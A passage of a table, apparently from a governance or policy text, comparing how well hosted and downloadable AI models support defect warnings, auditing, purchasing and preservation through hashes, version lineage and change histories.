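| Warning users of a defect | Hashes of affected files, lineage, corrected version | Provider can replace the model for everyone | Exact copies only; **no** for many modified ones |
| Auditing and enforcement | Tested version, link to the served version, change history | **No** | Yes for the files, **no** for most services that run them |
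| Purchasing | Snapshot, retirement date, notice period, permitted changes | Partly; serving changes are often undisclosed | Yes for the files, partly for services |
| Preservation | Complete artefact, serving settings, published hash | **No** | Files yes, original serving settings often not |
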